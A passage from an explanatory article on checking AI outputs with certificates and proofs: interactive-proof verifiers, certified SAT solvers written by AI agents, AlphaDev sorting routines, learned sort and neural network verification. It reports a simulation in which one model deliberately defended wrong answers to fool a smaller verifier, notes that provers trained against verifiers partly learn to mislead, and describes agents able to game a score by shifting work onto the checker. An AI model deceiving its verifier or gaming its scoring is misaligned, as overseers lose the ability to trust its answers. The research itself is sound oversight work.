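This asymmetry helps under distribution shift. On unfamiliar inputs, the model may prove far fewer of its answers, but the verifier is no more likely to accept a wrong one. If the verifier has no bugs, the user gets fewer answers but no false ones.

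Self-proving models need an exact specification, which excludes tasks like rating films, and each model handles a single task. They also need proofs to learn from. For the GCD, these came from the Euclidean algorithm, which already solves the problem. A model that outperforms every known algorithm may have no such source of proofs. Reinforcement learning does not need example proofs, but it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Developers could also work backwards from solutions, for example by multiplying primes to create numbers whose factors are known. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn how the problems were constructed instead of how to solve them.

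### When the verifier also learns

Many tasks have no hand-written verifier. For example, it is hard to write a program that decides whether code meets a specification written in English. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore trained the verifier as well as the prover in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024).

The first task was graph isomorphism, with verifiers too limited to solve it alone. After training with a prover that answered its questions, a verifier classified the graphs almost perfectly. The second task was to detect subtle bugs in Python programs. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. The best protocols raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with training it alone.

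Hammond and Adam-Day proved that a valid interactive proof corresponds to an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds. Reaching that equilibrium requires minimising the verifier's error on its worst input, but ordinary training minimises its average error. Their experiments did not use some of the more advanced methods they describe for closing this gap. Soundness is therefore measured on a test set, and a prover that was not tested may still find an argument that fools the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the approach does not yet guarantee safety, and that training a prover against a verifier partly trains it to mislead.

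### Human verifiers who make mistakes

The verifier may also be a person, who can misread a number or lose concentration. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extended the theory to this case. Let *q* be the largest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person performs it correctly, and *c* the smallest probability that they do perform it correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

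1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

For Freivalds' test, *q* is 1/2. With *c* = 0.9, the bound rises only from 0.50 to 0.55, and 20 checks still reduce the risk of accepting a wrong product to about one in 156,000. The greater risk is rejecting a correct product. If one failed check is enough for rejection, a correct product is certain to be accepted only if the person makes no mistakes, and the chance of making none in 20 checks is 12%.

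A human review can therefore be too long as well as too short. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a reviewer checking the product of two 20 by 20 matrices should accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and reject a right one at most 10% of the time. They assume that the person performs each Freivalds check correctly about 99% of the time, and that the language model supplies usable intermediate results equally often. Five checks then meet both targets, while four accept wrong products too often and six reject right ones too often. Multiplying the matrices directly, which they assume people get right 93.8% of the time, also accepts wrong products too often. However, these reliabilities are invented, and if direct multiplication is somewhat easier than they assume, it meets both targets too.

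Checks that rarely expose an error are much less practical for people. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where the organizer checks one at random each time. If a single requirement fails and the organizer notices the failure 90% of the time when checking it, the organizer needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting the schedule to 5%. Going through the whole list once takes 100 checks.

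In their experiments, which were simulations without human participants, one language model questioned another and then accepted or rejected its answer, without any prescribed checks. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of them. This rose to 9% when the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing. Sonnet answered honestly on harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects. Haiku accepted 32% of its wrong initial answers unchanged, and 25% of its right ones.

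## SAT solvers written by AI and the proofs they must supply

AI systems now write some of the fastest SAT solvers, and a small checker that has itself been proved correct can confirm their answers. A solver's input is a formula made of clauses. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or", as in "*a* or not *b*", and the formula is true when every clause is true. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable otherwise.

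Engineers use SAT solvers to check, for example, whether two circuits always give the same output. They write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the outputs differ. Any satisfying assignment contains such an input. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuits are equivalent.

A satisfiable answer is easy to check because the assignment is the certificate. The checker puts the values into the formula and confirms that every clause is true. An unsatisfiable answer means that no assignment works, and a formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10^30 assignments. Checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years, so the solver needs to supply a proof that rules out many assignments at once.

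### A proof in two steps

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal may come to a meeting, and that *a*, *b* and *c* stand for "Ann comes", "Ben comes" and "Cal comes". There are four requirements:

1. *a* or *b* (Ann or Ben comes)
2. *a* or not *b* (if Ben comes, so does Ann)
3. not *a* or *c* (if Ann comes, so does Cal)
4. not *a* or not *c* (Ann and Cal do not both come)

No assignment satisfies all four clauses. The proof is a list of new clauses, and the checker tests each one before adding it to the formula. Here the first new clause is "*a*". To test it, the checker supposes that *a* is false. Clause 1 then forces *b* to be true, which contradicts clause 2, so *a* must be true.

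The second new clause is the empty clause, which can never be true because it contains nothing. The checker now has *a*, so clause 3 forces *c* to be true, which makes clause 4 false. A formula that implies the empty clause is unsatisfiable, so the proof is complete. With the variables numbered from 1, the whole proof file is "1 0" on one line and "0" on the next, where each 0 marks the end of a clause.

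The checker follows forced values, without guessing, until it reaches a contradiction. If it doesn't reach one, it rejects the step. The hard part is finding the right clauses, which the solver does. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They try values, and when these lead to a contradiction, they derive a new clause that prevents the same mistake. A solver that tried *a* = false here would learn the clause "*a*". The learned clauses, in order, form the proof.

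DRAT, a widely used proof format, also allows some clauses that do not follow from the formula, as long as adding them cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. A clause *C* qualifies if it contains a literal *p* (a variable or its negation) such that, for every clause *D* containing not-*p*, combining *C* with the rest of *D* gives a clause that passes the test above.

This is safe because any assignment that satisfies the formula but makes *C* false can be changed to satisfy both by making *p* true. That change could make a clause *D* false only if *D* contains not-*p*. The combined clause follows from the formula, so it was true before the change. Since *C* was false, some literal in the rest of *D* must have been true, and it still is, so *D* stays true. This rule lets a proof introduce abbreviations, such as a new variable that stands for "*a* and *b*", which can make the proof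 much shorter.

The D in DRAT stands for deletion. A proof can include instructions for the checker to drop clauses it no longer needs, which saves time. Deletion is safe because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

### Verified checkers and the competition's rules

A DRAT proof leaves out details such as which clauses force which values. In the standard tools, as *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) describes, an ordinary program called an elaborator fills in these details, and a formally verified checker then checks the result. "Formally verified" means that there is a computer-checked proof that the checker accepts a proof only if the formula is unsatisfiable. A bug in the elaborator can therefore cause a valid proof to be rejected, but it cannot make the checker accept a false claim of unsatisfiability.

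Two other formats allow different kinds of reasoning. In DPR, a proof step can include a witness, a set of values that shows why the new clause is safe. VeriPB works with inequalities, treating true as 1 and false as 0, so that "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* ≥ 1. This suits counting arguments. For example, if three rooks must each occupy a row of a two-row board, and no row may hold more than one, adding the inequalities gives the contradiction 3 ≤ 2.

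The SAT Competition has compared solvers since 2002. Its Main track, for solvers that run on a single processor core, requires certificates for both "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" answers. According to the competition's *Output Format*, developers can choose among proof tools, including those for DPR, GRAT (which takes DRAT proofs) and VeriPB. One wrong answer or certificate disqualifies a solver under the competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. The solver imagined earlier, which returned "unsatisfiable" for everything, would therefore be disqualified after its first formula.

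### From NeuroSAT to evolved solvers

NeuroSAT, a neural network that Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced in 2018, could not have met these rules. It took in a formula and output a verdict on whether the formula was satisfiable. On random formulas with 40 variables, half of them satisfiable, it was right about 85% of the time. For 70% of the satisfiable ones, the researchers could extract a satisfying assignment from the network's internal state and check it. But NeuroSAT also called 27% of the satisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. An unsatisfiable verdict meant little more than that it had not found a solution, and it gave no proof that would separate the wrong verdicts from the correct ones.

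Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner then used a simplified version of the network to predict which variables were likely to matter in a proof, and an ordinary solver used the predictions to decide where to search. With these predictions, the solver MiniSat solved 10% more of the 2018 competition's formulas, and its answers did not depend on the network being right.

More recent work uses language models to rewrite the solver's code. AutoSAT, by Yiwen Sun and colleagues (2026), uses them to improve heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a CDCL solver's search. It outperformed MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets and the much stronger solver Kissat on four. Green and colleagues note that AutoSAT and a related system, AutoModSAT, let the language model change at most nine heuristics in a simplified solver. A heuristic should affect only the order of the search, but an error in the new code could still break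 the solver, so its answers need checking despite this limit.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe SATLUTION in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*. They started from five solvers entered in the 2024 competition and let two Claude models edit the entire code, which ran to tens of thousands of lines. One model planned the changes and the other made them. After each of the 70 rounds, the system checked the new solver's answers and proofs, measured its speed on the 2024 competition's formulas, and passed the results back to the models.

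Yu and colleagues then ran the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which had not been used to evolve them. The best one solved 347, while the competition's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 on the same machines. AE-Kissat-MAB's official total was 327 of 400, on different hardware. Yu and colleagues call this a victory over a human-designed solver, but Green and colleagues say that AE-Kissat-MAB's developers had also used language models to optimize it.

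SATLUTION discarded four variants that failed the checks on their answers or proofs, 11 that crashed on some formulas, and nine that became much slower. Measuring running time alone would not have caught the first four.

### A solver for every family

Green and colleagues had an AI agent write solvers from scratch. Each solver had to work on only one family of formulas, a group with a common origin such as a particular puzzle or circuit-checking tool. The study covered all 189 families in the Global Benchmark Database, a collection of 31,809 formulas from over twenty years of competitions.

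The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had access to only 80% of a family's formulas, and the researchers tested its solvers on the other 20%. Each run allowed two hours of work and up to ten trial evaluations. The average run took an hour and a half and cost $37.

Many of these solvers identify the problem a formula encodes and solve it directly. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting rows. A general-purpose CDCL solver works only with the clauses, and on some kinds of problem it can need exponentially long proofs even though a specialised method would solve them with little work. The solvers that Green and colleagues selected total nearly 500,000 lines of code, but a user who checks every certificate does not have to read them.

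Green and colleagues compared solvers using a version of the competition's score, called PAR-2, in which lower is better. A solver's score on each formula is its running time if it answers correctly within the limit, here 600 seconds, and twice the limit otherwise. They divided the existing solver's average score by the specialist's, so a ratio of 10 means the specialist's average was a tenth of the existing solver's. For each family, the existing solver was whichever of the last four competition winners did best on the formulas the agent could study.

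The specialists were better by a geometric mean factor of 12, an average that limits the influence of a few very large gains. They outperformed the existing solver on 121 of the 189 families, and on 32 of those by a factor of more than 1,000. A failure counts as 1,200 seconds, so some of these gains come from solving formulas that the existing solver could not finish.

Green and colleagues ran three agents on each family, one for each proof format, and kept the solver that did best on the formulas the agents could study. The 12-fold gain therefore cost about $110 a family. A single run cost $37 and gave an average 4.4-fold gain.

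### The cost of checking

With checking time included for both sides, the average gain falls from 12 to 5. The specialists still win on 121 families, but nine of their earlier wins become losses and nine earlier losses become wins.

The effect of proof checking varies enormously between problem families. On one family of parity problems, the specialist solver is about 323,000 times better with or without checking. On a family called purdom-instances, the specialist is 917 times better without checking but 3.6 times worse with it, because its proofs take little computation to produce but a lot to check.

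The scoring rule helps explain this. The agents had instructions to limit the checker's work, but their score counted only solving time. An agent could therefore improve its score by moving work from the solver to the checker, as long as the checker finished within its own 6,000-second limit.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that solvers had 5,000 seconds and proof checkers had 45,000. A formula counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time, but otherwise checking did not affect the ranking. The organizers found that checking takes roughly as long as solving, though it is much faster with LRAT, a format in which the proof names the clauses needed at each step. They raised the idea of a track that adds solving and checking times together.

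If checking a proof takes about as long as solving the formula, a certified answer from an ordinary solver takes roughly twice as long as an uncertified one. A specialized solver that finishes in a fraction of a second may save almost no time overall if its proof takes minutes to check. For very fast solvers, a better proof format or checker can save more time than a faster solver.

### Seven rejected answers

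Green and colleagues also ran each specialist on the other families, using up to 100 formulas from each. Almost all the specialists (97%) include some test for formulas that don't fit the expected structure, and most quickly returned "unknown" on most other families. The checking tools rejected answers in seven of the more than 35,000 pairings of a solver with another family.

Six of the seven were false alarms, all involving a family of formulas about multiplication circuits. They came from a bug in dpr-trim, the elaborator for DPR proofs, which mishandled clauses that contained the same literal twice. Green and colleagues reported the bug along with a fix.

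The seventh was a real error. A solver written for chip-routing problems read its input in blocks of 64 kilobytes. If a minus sign was the last character of a block, the solver lost it, so "not *x*" became "*x*" and the solver worked on the wrong formula. This could happen only when a clause was longer than 64 kilobytes.

Like the bug in Bentley's binary search, this one appears only on very large inputs and is easy to miss in ordinary testing. Nobody had to anticipate the bug to catch it, because the checker reads the original formula independently of the solver, so an answer to the altered formula failed the check.

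### The 2026 competition

The 2026 SAT Competition had separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. According to the competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers follow the same rules as the others in their track but cannot win its regular prizes. The best of each kind receives its own award.

Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred of their prototype specialists into one general-purpose solver, which they say "won the SAT track". The overall Main track title went to a different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, which solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Green and colleagues also list satsuma-iter+kissat as the overall winner, and they compare their specialists with it and other existing solvers.

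"SAT" most likely means the ranking on satisfiable formulas alone, since the 2025 results use it for that ranking and "UNSAT" for the one on unsatisfiable formulas. Green and colleagues do not say whether their solver beat every entrant or only the other AI-generated ones.

The difference between the "SAT" and overall rankings matters because a solver can be much stronger on one kind of formula. In 2025, AE-Kissat-MAB came first on satisfiable formulas, with 173 solved, but was not among the top three on unsatisfiable ones. A satisfiable formula needs only an assignment as its certificate, so winning the "SAT" ranking is no evidence that a solver can produce good proofs.

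Mallob-quick won the Parallel track, where solvers use many cores at once, by solving 300 formulas. In *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, its developers, Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026), state that their code was not AI-tuned and contains no lines generated by AI systems acting autonomously. The Parallel track does not require proofs for unsatisfiable formulas. A second version of the solver, which checked its reasoning as it ran, did significantly worse. It also used a different underlying solver, which may explain some of the gap, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking.

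### Success on the next formula

A certificate proves that one answer is right, but it is no evidence that the solver will answer the next formula, or do so quickly.

Green and colleagues' worst result came from a family of ten distinct formulas about graph colouring and one shuffled formula, in which someone had renamed the variables and reordered the clauses. Shuffling cannot change whether a formula is satisfiable. By chance, the shuffled formula was in the hidden test set, so the agent never saw one like it and wrote a specialist solver that could not handle it. Its score on the family was about 10,000 times worse than the existing solver's, but without that formula it was 14 times better. In other families, the specialists did well on shuffled formulas.

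A larger test of the same kind used specialist solvers inside five real systems. The agents wrote the solvers using formulas from these systems, and Green and colleagues tested them on new problems. The gains in this table cover only problems that both the specialist solver and the system's usual tool finished.

| System | Finished by usual tool | Finished by specialist | With checking | Gain | Gain with checking |
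|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan (circuits) | 16 of 16 | 8 | 8 | 3.47 | 2.17 |
| ORFS (circuits) | 32 of 32 | 32 | 32 | 2.81 | 1.21 |
| CBMC (C programs) | 15 of 15 | 14 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Kani (Rust programs) | 7 of 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Conda (software packages) | 4 of 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Only the ORFS specialist finished every problem and was faster with checking time included. The OpenTitan specialist was faster on half of the new circuits and returned "unsupported" on the other half. The CBMC and Kani specialists had beaten existing solvers on hidden formulas from the original workloads, but inside the real systems they were slower than the usual tools, partly because those tools do not produce proofs by default and some reuse work from one formula to the next, which the specialists cannot do.

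These failures wasted time but did not produce wrong answers. A user who needs an answer every time can run a general-purpose solver alongside the specialized one and take whichever certified answer arrives first.

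## Sorting and other cases with guarantees for every input

Merge sort needs no certificates because its proof covers every list in advance, and some learned models and AI-written programs can have the same kind of guarantee. If a program is simple enough, passing a finite set of tests proves it correct for every input. If a model only makes guesses inside a procedure that has its own proof of correctness, that proof still applies. For some small networks, a program can prove that the network is correct for every input.

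### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Large sorting functions break a list into short pieces and pass them to routines that sort three, four or five items, so small speedups in these routines add up. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that writes such routines in assembly language, where each line is one processor instruction. AlphaDev adds one instruction at a time, like a move in a game, and earns a reward for correct outputs and for short or fast programs. A neural network guides the search, but the finished routine doesn't contain one.

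AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. For four items it matches the human 28, and for five it has 42 instead of 46. The team's C++ translations of the routines became part of libc++, a widely used standard library.

The time to sort five 32-bit integers fell by up to 71%. For 262,144 integers, it fell by 1.7% on an ARM processor and 1.0% on an Intel one, and did not change significantly on an AMD one. Sorting longer lists of decimal numbers on the Intel processor mostly became slower, by up to 2%. Removing one of 18 instructions cannot explain the largest gains. Mankowitz and colleagues also credit the absence of branches, the points where a processor has to predict which instruction comes next.

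They also reported a brute-force proof that no routine for sorting three items has fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) then presented one with 14, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which looks up each item's destination in a small table. The brute-force result can therefore hold only for a restricted set of instructions. Neri also wrote a plain C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions, yet AlphaDev's routine took 6% to 29% longer in six measurements.

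Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, specified their instruction set exactly: copy, compare, and two kinds of conditional move, which copy a value only if the last comparison had a particular result. Their search ran on a notebook computer and took about a hundredth of the time AlphaDev's did to find routines. They proved that sorting four items takes at least 20 of these instructions. Adding four to load the items and four to store them gives 28, the length of AlphaDev's routine.

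### How many tests cover every list

AlphaDev's sorting routines for a fixed number of items only copy and compare numbers. They therefore treat lists with the same relative order, such as [3, 1, 2] and [900, −5, 20], in the same way. A routine that correctly sorts one list for each possible relative order will correctly sort every list of that length.

Three numbers have six possible orders if they are all different. There are six more patterns if exactly two are equal and one more if all three are equal, for a total of 13. Five items have 120 orders without ties and 541 patterns when ties are included. Mankowitz and colleagues tested candidate programs on all of these patterns. For a routine of this kind, passing those tests amounts to a proof that it sorts every input correctly.

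Ullrich and Hack argue that the orders without ties are enough for their instruction set, but that is not true in general. Take a correct routine for three items and add these steps at the end: save a copy of the first item, overwrite the first item with the third, and put the saved copy back if it is smaller than the second item. If the three numbers are different, the saved copy is always smaller, so the routine passes all six tests. Given [2, 2, 9], it returns [9, 2, 9]. (The three-item routine that Ullrich and Hack print does handle ties correctly.)

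A routine that does arithmetic may treat every input differently, so it needs far more tests. AlphaDev's routine for decoding numbers in the VarInt format ran about three times as fast as the human version. Mankowitz and colleagues checked its correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. There are about 1.1 trillion possible five-byte inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 18 minutes, which is practical for a finished routine but not for each of the millions of candidates in a search.

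The test results also apply only to the program that was tested. The library contains a C++ translation of that program, which a compiler turns back into machine code, so a tester who wants the same guarantee for the library has to rerun the tests on the compiled version.

### The 0–1 principle

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps and is unrelated to neural networks. Each step compares the items in two positions and puts the smaller in the first and the larger in the second. The 0–1 principle states that if a sorting network sorts every list of zeros and ones of a given length, it sorts every list of that length. A network for five items can therefore be verified by testing the 32 possible five-item lists of zeros and ones, which are fewer than the 120 orders of five different numbers.

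To see why, we can pick a threshold and replace every number below it with 0 and every other number with 1. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so a compare-and-swap step gives the same result whether the replacement happens before or after it. The same is true of the whole network, since it consists of these steps. If the network makes a mistake on some list and puts 7 before 4, then with a threshold of 7 it puts a 1 before a 0, so it also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

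The zero-one principle does not cover merge sort, because the positions merge sort compares depend on earlier results. It does not automatically cover AlphaDev's routines either, because they can use conditional moves that are not part of complete swaps. Mankowitz and colleagues give a program of 26 instructions that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but fails on [4, 3, 2, 1]. This can happen even with three items. Any list of three zeros and ones contains a repeated value, so a program that fails only when all three numbers differ still sorts all eight of those lists.

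Mankowitz and colleagues proved that the principle still holds for programs that meet an extra condition. On every list of zeros and ones, whenever a comparison finds two equal values, any conditional move that depends on it must involve only values equal to those two. This condition can also be checked using only lists of zeros and ones, which reduces the number of tests for eight items from 545,835 to 256. However, the condition excludes some correct programs from the search, possibly including shorter ones.

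### Explaining the missing instruction

Even 0–1 tests become impossible as lists get longer, since there are about 3.4 × 10^38 lists of 128 zeros and ones. In *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024) avoided this limit by working out why AlphaDev's shorter programs are correct.

A processor usually needs four instructions for a compare-and-swap step: one to copy an item to a spare location, one to compare the two items, and two conditional moves. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp found that AlphaDev's programs were ordinary sorting networks with some of the copies missing. A copy is unnecessary if the spare location already holds the right value.

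For three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, the network first sorts *b* and *c* into *p* ≤ *q*. It then compares *a* with *q* and keeps the smaller as *s*. The last step compares *s* with *p* and would normally start by copying *s*, but for any three numbers, the program can use an old copy of *a* instead. If *s* is smaller than *p*, it is also smaller than *q*, so it must be *a*. Otherwise, the program overwrites the copy, so its value doesn't matter.

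Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp automated the argument. For each compare-and-swap step, a solver looks for numbers that would make removing the copy unsafe. They proved that checking only zeros and ones is enough, so a SAT solver can do the check. Starting from a standard family of sorting networks, they removed copies from networks that sort up to 128 items. For seven items they saved four instructions, while AlphaDev had saved two. For five items they saved three and AlphaDev saved four, because AlphaDev also reused a value loaded from memory. People can read the resulting method, and each use comes with a proof, so the AI system's discovery is now close to a textbook algorithm.

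### Learned guesses inside a proved procedure

Few learned models are simple enough to test on every input, but a model's guesses don't need to be right if they only guide a procedure that has been proved correct, as the choice of pivots does in quicksort.

Ani Kristo and colleagues introduced Learned Sort in 2020. It trains a small model on a sample of the list to estimate the fraction of items smaller than a given value. Multiplying this fraction by the list's length gives a predicted position. The program moves each item to roughly that position, then fixes any mistakes with insertion sort, a textbook algorithm that moves each item left past any larger ones.

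Suppose the list is [870, 120, 430, 450, 20] and the model has learned that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000. It predicts position 5 × 870/1,000 = 4.35 for 870, and 0.6, 2.15, 2.25 and 0.1 for the others. With positions numbered from 0, rounding down puts 120 and 20 in position 0, 430 and 450 in position 2, and 870 in position 4. Reading the items in that order gives [120, 20, 430, 450, 870], which insertion sort can fix with one swap.

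The final list is in order whatever the model predicts. The code that moves the items must also not lose or duplicate any, but it is ordinary code that people can check in the usual way. In Kristo and colleagues' tests, Learned Sort was about three times as fast on average as the C++ standard library's sort.

Insertion sort's speed depends on the model. If the model puts each item in a million-item list within ten places of where it belongs, insertion sort makes at most ten million swaps. If the model puts the list in reverse order, insertion sort makes about 500 billion. Merge sort never needs more than 20 million comparisons for a list of that length, so a program can limit the damage by switching to it after a set number of steps.

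Learned indexes use a similar idea to find records in a database. Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed them in 2018 as a replacement for traditional search structures. The database keeps its keys in sorted order, and a model predicts each key's position. After training, the builder runs the model on every stored key and records the largest error. If that error is 100 positions, a search for a stored key covers at most 201 positions, which takes at most eight comparisons. Searching a million keys without a prediction takes up to 20.

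Every stored key lies within the recorded distance of its prediction, so if a search of that range doesn't find a key, the database doesn't contain it. The guarantee is weaker for a question such as "What is the first key above 5,000?" If 5,000 is not a stored key, nobody has measured the model's error on it. A learned index may predict a faraway position for such a key, as Lin, He and colleagues point out in *NN4SysBench*, a collection of test problems for verifying networks in computer systems. If the model's predictions never decrease as the key increases, the stored keys on either side limit the error for the missing key. The builder also has to measure the errors again after adding keys, because 500 insertions at the front move every later key by 500 places.

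### Consistency and robustness

Researchers who work on algorithms with predictions study how much a good prediction improves an algorithm's performance and how much a bad one can worsen it. Thodoris Lykouris and Sergei Vassilvitskii introduced two measures for this in 2018. Both compare the quantity an algorithm is meant to minimize with a benchmark, usually the lowest value possible with full knowledge of the future. An algorithm is α-consistent if this quantity is at most α times the benchmark when the prediction is perfect, and β-robust if it is at most β times the benchmark whatever the prediction.

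Searching a sorted list shows how this works. Binary search repeatedly compares the target with the middle item and discards half of the list, so it needs at most 20 comparisons for a million items. With a predicted position, a search can start there and look 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away, in the direction of the target, until it reaches or passes it. It then uses binary search between the last two places it looked. If the prediction is wrong by η places, with η at least 2, the search takes at most

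2⌈log₂ η⌉ + 1

comparisons, where the brackets mean rounding up.

| Error in the prediction | Comparisons at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 15 |
| 512 | 19 |
| 500,000 | 39 |

A perfect prediction therefore reduces the search to one comparison, and a very bad one makes it take roughly twice as many comparisons as binary search. If the prediction is within 512 places of the target, the search is guaranteed to take fewer than binary search's maximum of 20 comparisons. It finds the target in every case and, unlike a learned index, doesn't require the user to know the model's largest error.

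Sometimes a designer has to trade consistency against robustness. Suppose skis cost $1 a day to rent or $100 to buy, and nobody knows how long the season will last. Without a prediction, a skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which always costs less than twice the ideal amount. Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar showed in 2018 how to use a prediction of the season's length. In one version of their rule, the skier buys on day 50 if the prediction is at least 100 days, and on day 200 otherwise. If the prediction is perfect, the skier pays at most 1.49 times the ideal amount. If it is wrong, the skier may pay almost three times the ideal amount. Relying more on the prediction would lower the first ratio and raise the second.

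### Bounding a network's output

When a network produces the answer directly, a guarantee for every input requires a proof about the network. A network verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a claim about the outputs, and tries to prove the claim for all of those inputs. Many networks are built from additions, multiplications by fixed weights, and a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

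Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and works out a range for every later number in the network. Take the tiny network

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

for *x* between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest version, tracks only the smallest and largest possible values. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−*x*), so their sum lies between 0 and 2. But *f*(*x*) is just the size of *x* without its sign, so the true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic overestimates it because it treats the two terms as independent, although they can't both be 1.

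The range of 0 to 2 is still valid, since it contains every possible output. It proves that the output never exceeds 3, but it is too loose to determine whether the output can exceed 1.

One remedy is case splitting. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the second is between 0 and 1, so the sum is also between 0 and 1. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the terms swap roles and the sum has the same bounds. Together the two cases prove the exact range.

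Another remedy is to keep track of how each number depends on the input. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above (*z* + 1)/2, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. The output is therefore at most

(*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1.

The two *x* terms cancel, which gives the correct upper limit without case splitting. In larger networks, the gaps between these lines and the true function accumulate, so modern verifiers combine linear bounds with case splitting.

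### Why complete verification is hard

Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Once it has decided whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the network is a linear function and the claim is easy to check. But 100 undecided ReLUs give up to 2^100 cases, as many as there are assignments to a SAT formula with 100 variables.

In fact, a network can encode a SAT formula. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. The clause "*a* or *b*" becomes

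1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*),

which is 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 1 and less than 1 otherwise. "Not *b*" becomes 1 − *b*. To discourage fractions, the network subtracts *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input *x*, an amount that is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. The output is the sum of the clauses minus these penalties.

For the four requirements about Ann, Ben and Cal's meeting, the output could reach 4 only if some assignment satisfied all four, so proving that it stays below 4 proves the formula unsatisfiable. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every SAT formula quickly. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, although many practical problems are much easier.

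The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests what verification tools can handle. Its test problems have included aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 weights and VGG16, an image classifier with about 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because the properties to be verified also differ. The VGG16 problems concern tiny changes to individual images. Under such changes, most of the network's ReLUs are either always active or always inactive, so the verifier has only one case to consider for each of them.

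The competition has also used problems from Lin and colleagues' collection, including learned indexes with 33,000 and 66,000 weights. The specification for a learned index has up to 150,000 rules, each giving a range of keys and the range of positions the network may predict for them. Unlike the builder's error measurements, these rules can cover keys that are not in the database.

### A network proved right on every allowed input

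For some mathematical tasks, the specification defines the right answer for every input, whereas a claim about small changes to an image doesn't establish that the classification is right. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) trained networks for one of these mathematical tasks and proved them correct. To their knowledge, these were the first networks for a precise computational task that an automatic verifier had proved correct without human input.

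Compressed sensing recovers a list *x* of *n* numbers from *m* < *n* measurements *y* = *Ax*, where *A* is a known matrix. Many lists fit the same measurements, so the task needs an assumption, usually that *x* is sparse (most of its entries are zero). The textbook method, basis pursuit, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the measurements. Nuclear norm minimization applies the same idea to the singular values of a matrix.

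Bunel and colleagues' networks take in the measurements and identify which entries of *x* are nonzero. Ordinary linear algebra then gives their values. The specification covers every *x* with exactly five nonzero entries, each between 0.5 and 1. The network's output for each entry must be positive if the entry is nonzero and negative if it is zero.

The researchers searched for inputs on which the network did badly and trained it on them, using a method that also keeps bounds tight. The verifier then combined linear bounds with case splitting, mainly on which entries are nonzero. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five nonzero entries out of 50.

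The verifier makes a separate case for each possible position of the next nonzero entry, so every case fixes one more of the five positions. Splitting on whether one particular entry is zero would be inefficient, because about 1.9 million of the choices of five positions would fall into one of the two cases. If the bounds prove the claim for every choice in a case, the verifier doesn't have to split that case further. If it has fixed all five positions and the bounds are still too loose, it splits the ranges of the values.

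The verifier proved every network correct for lists of 30, 40 and 50 numbers. Verification took from seconds to hours, and fewer measurements made it slower. Each network needs to be verified only once, and it then finds the nonzero entries in a couple of milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

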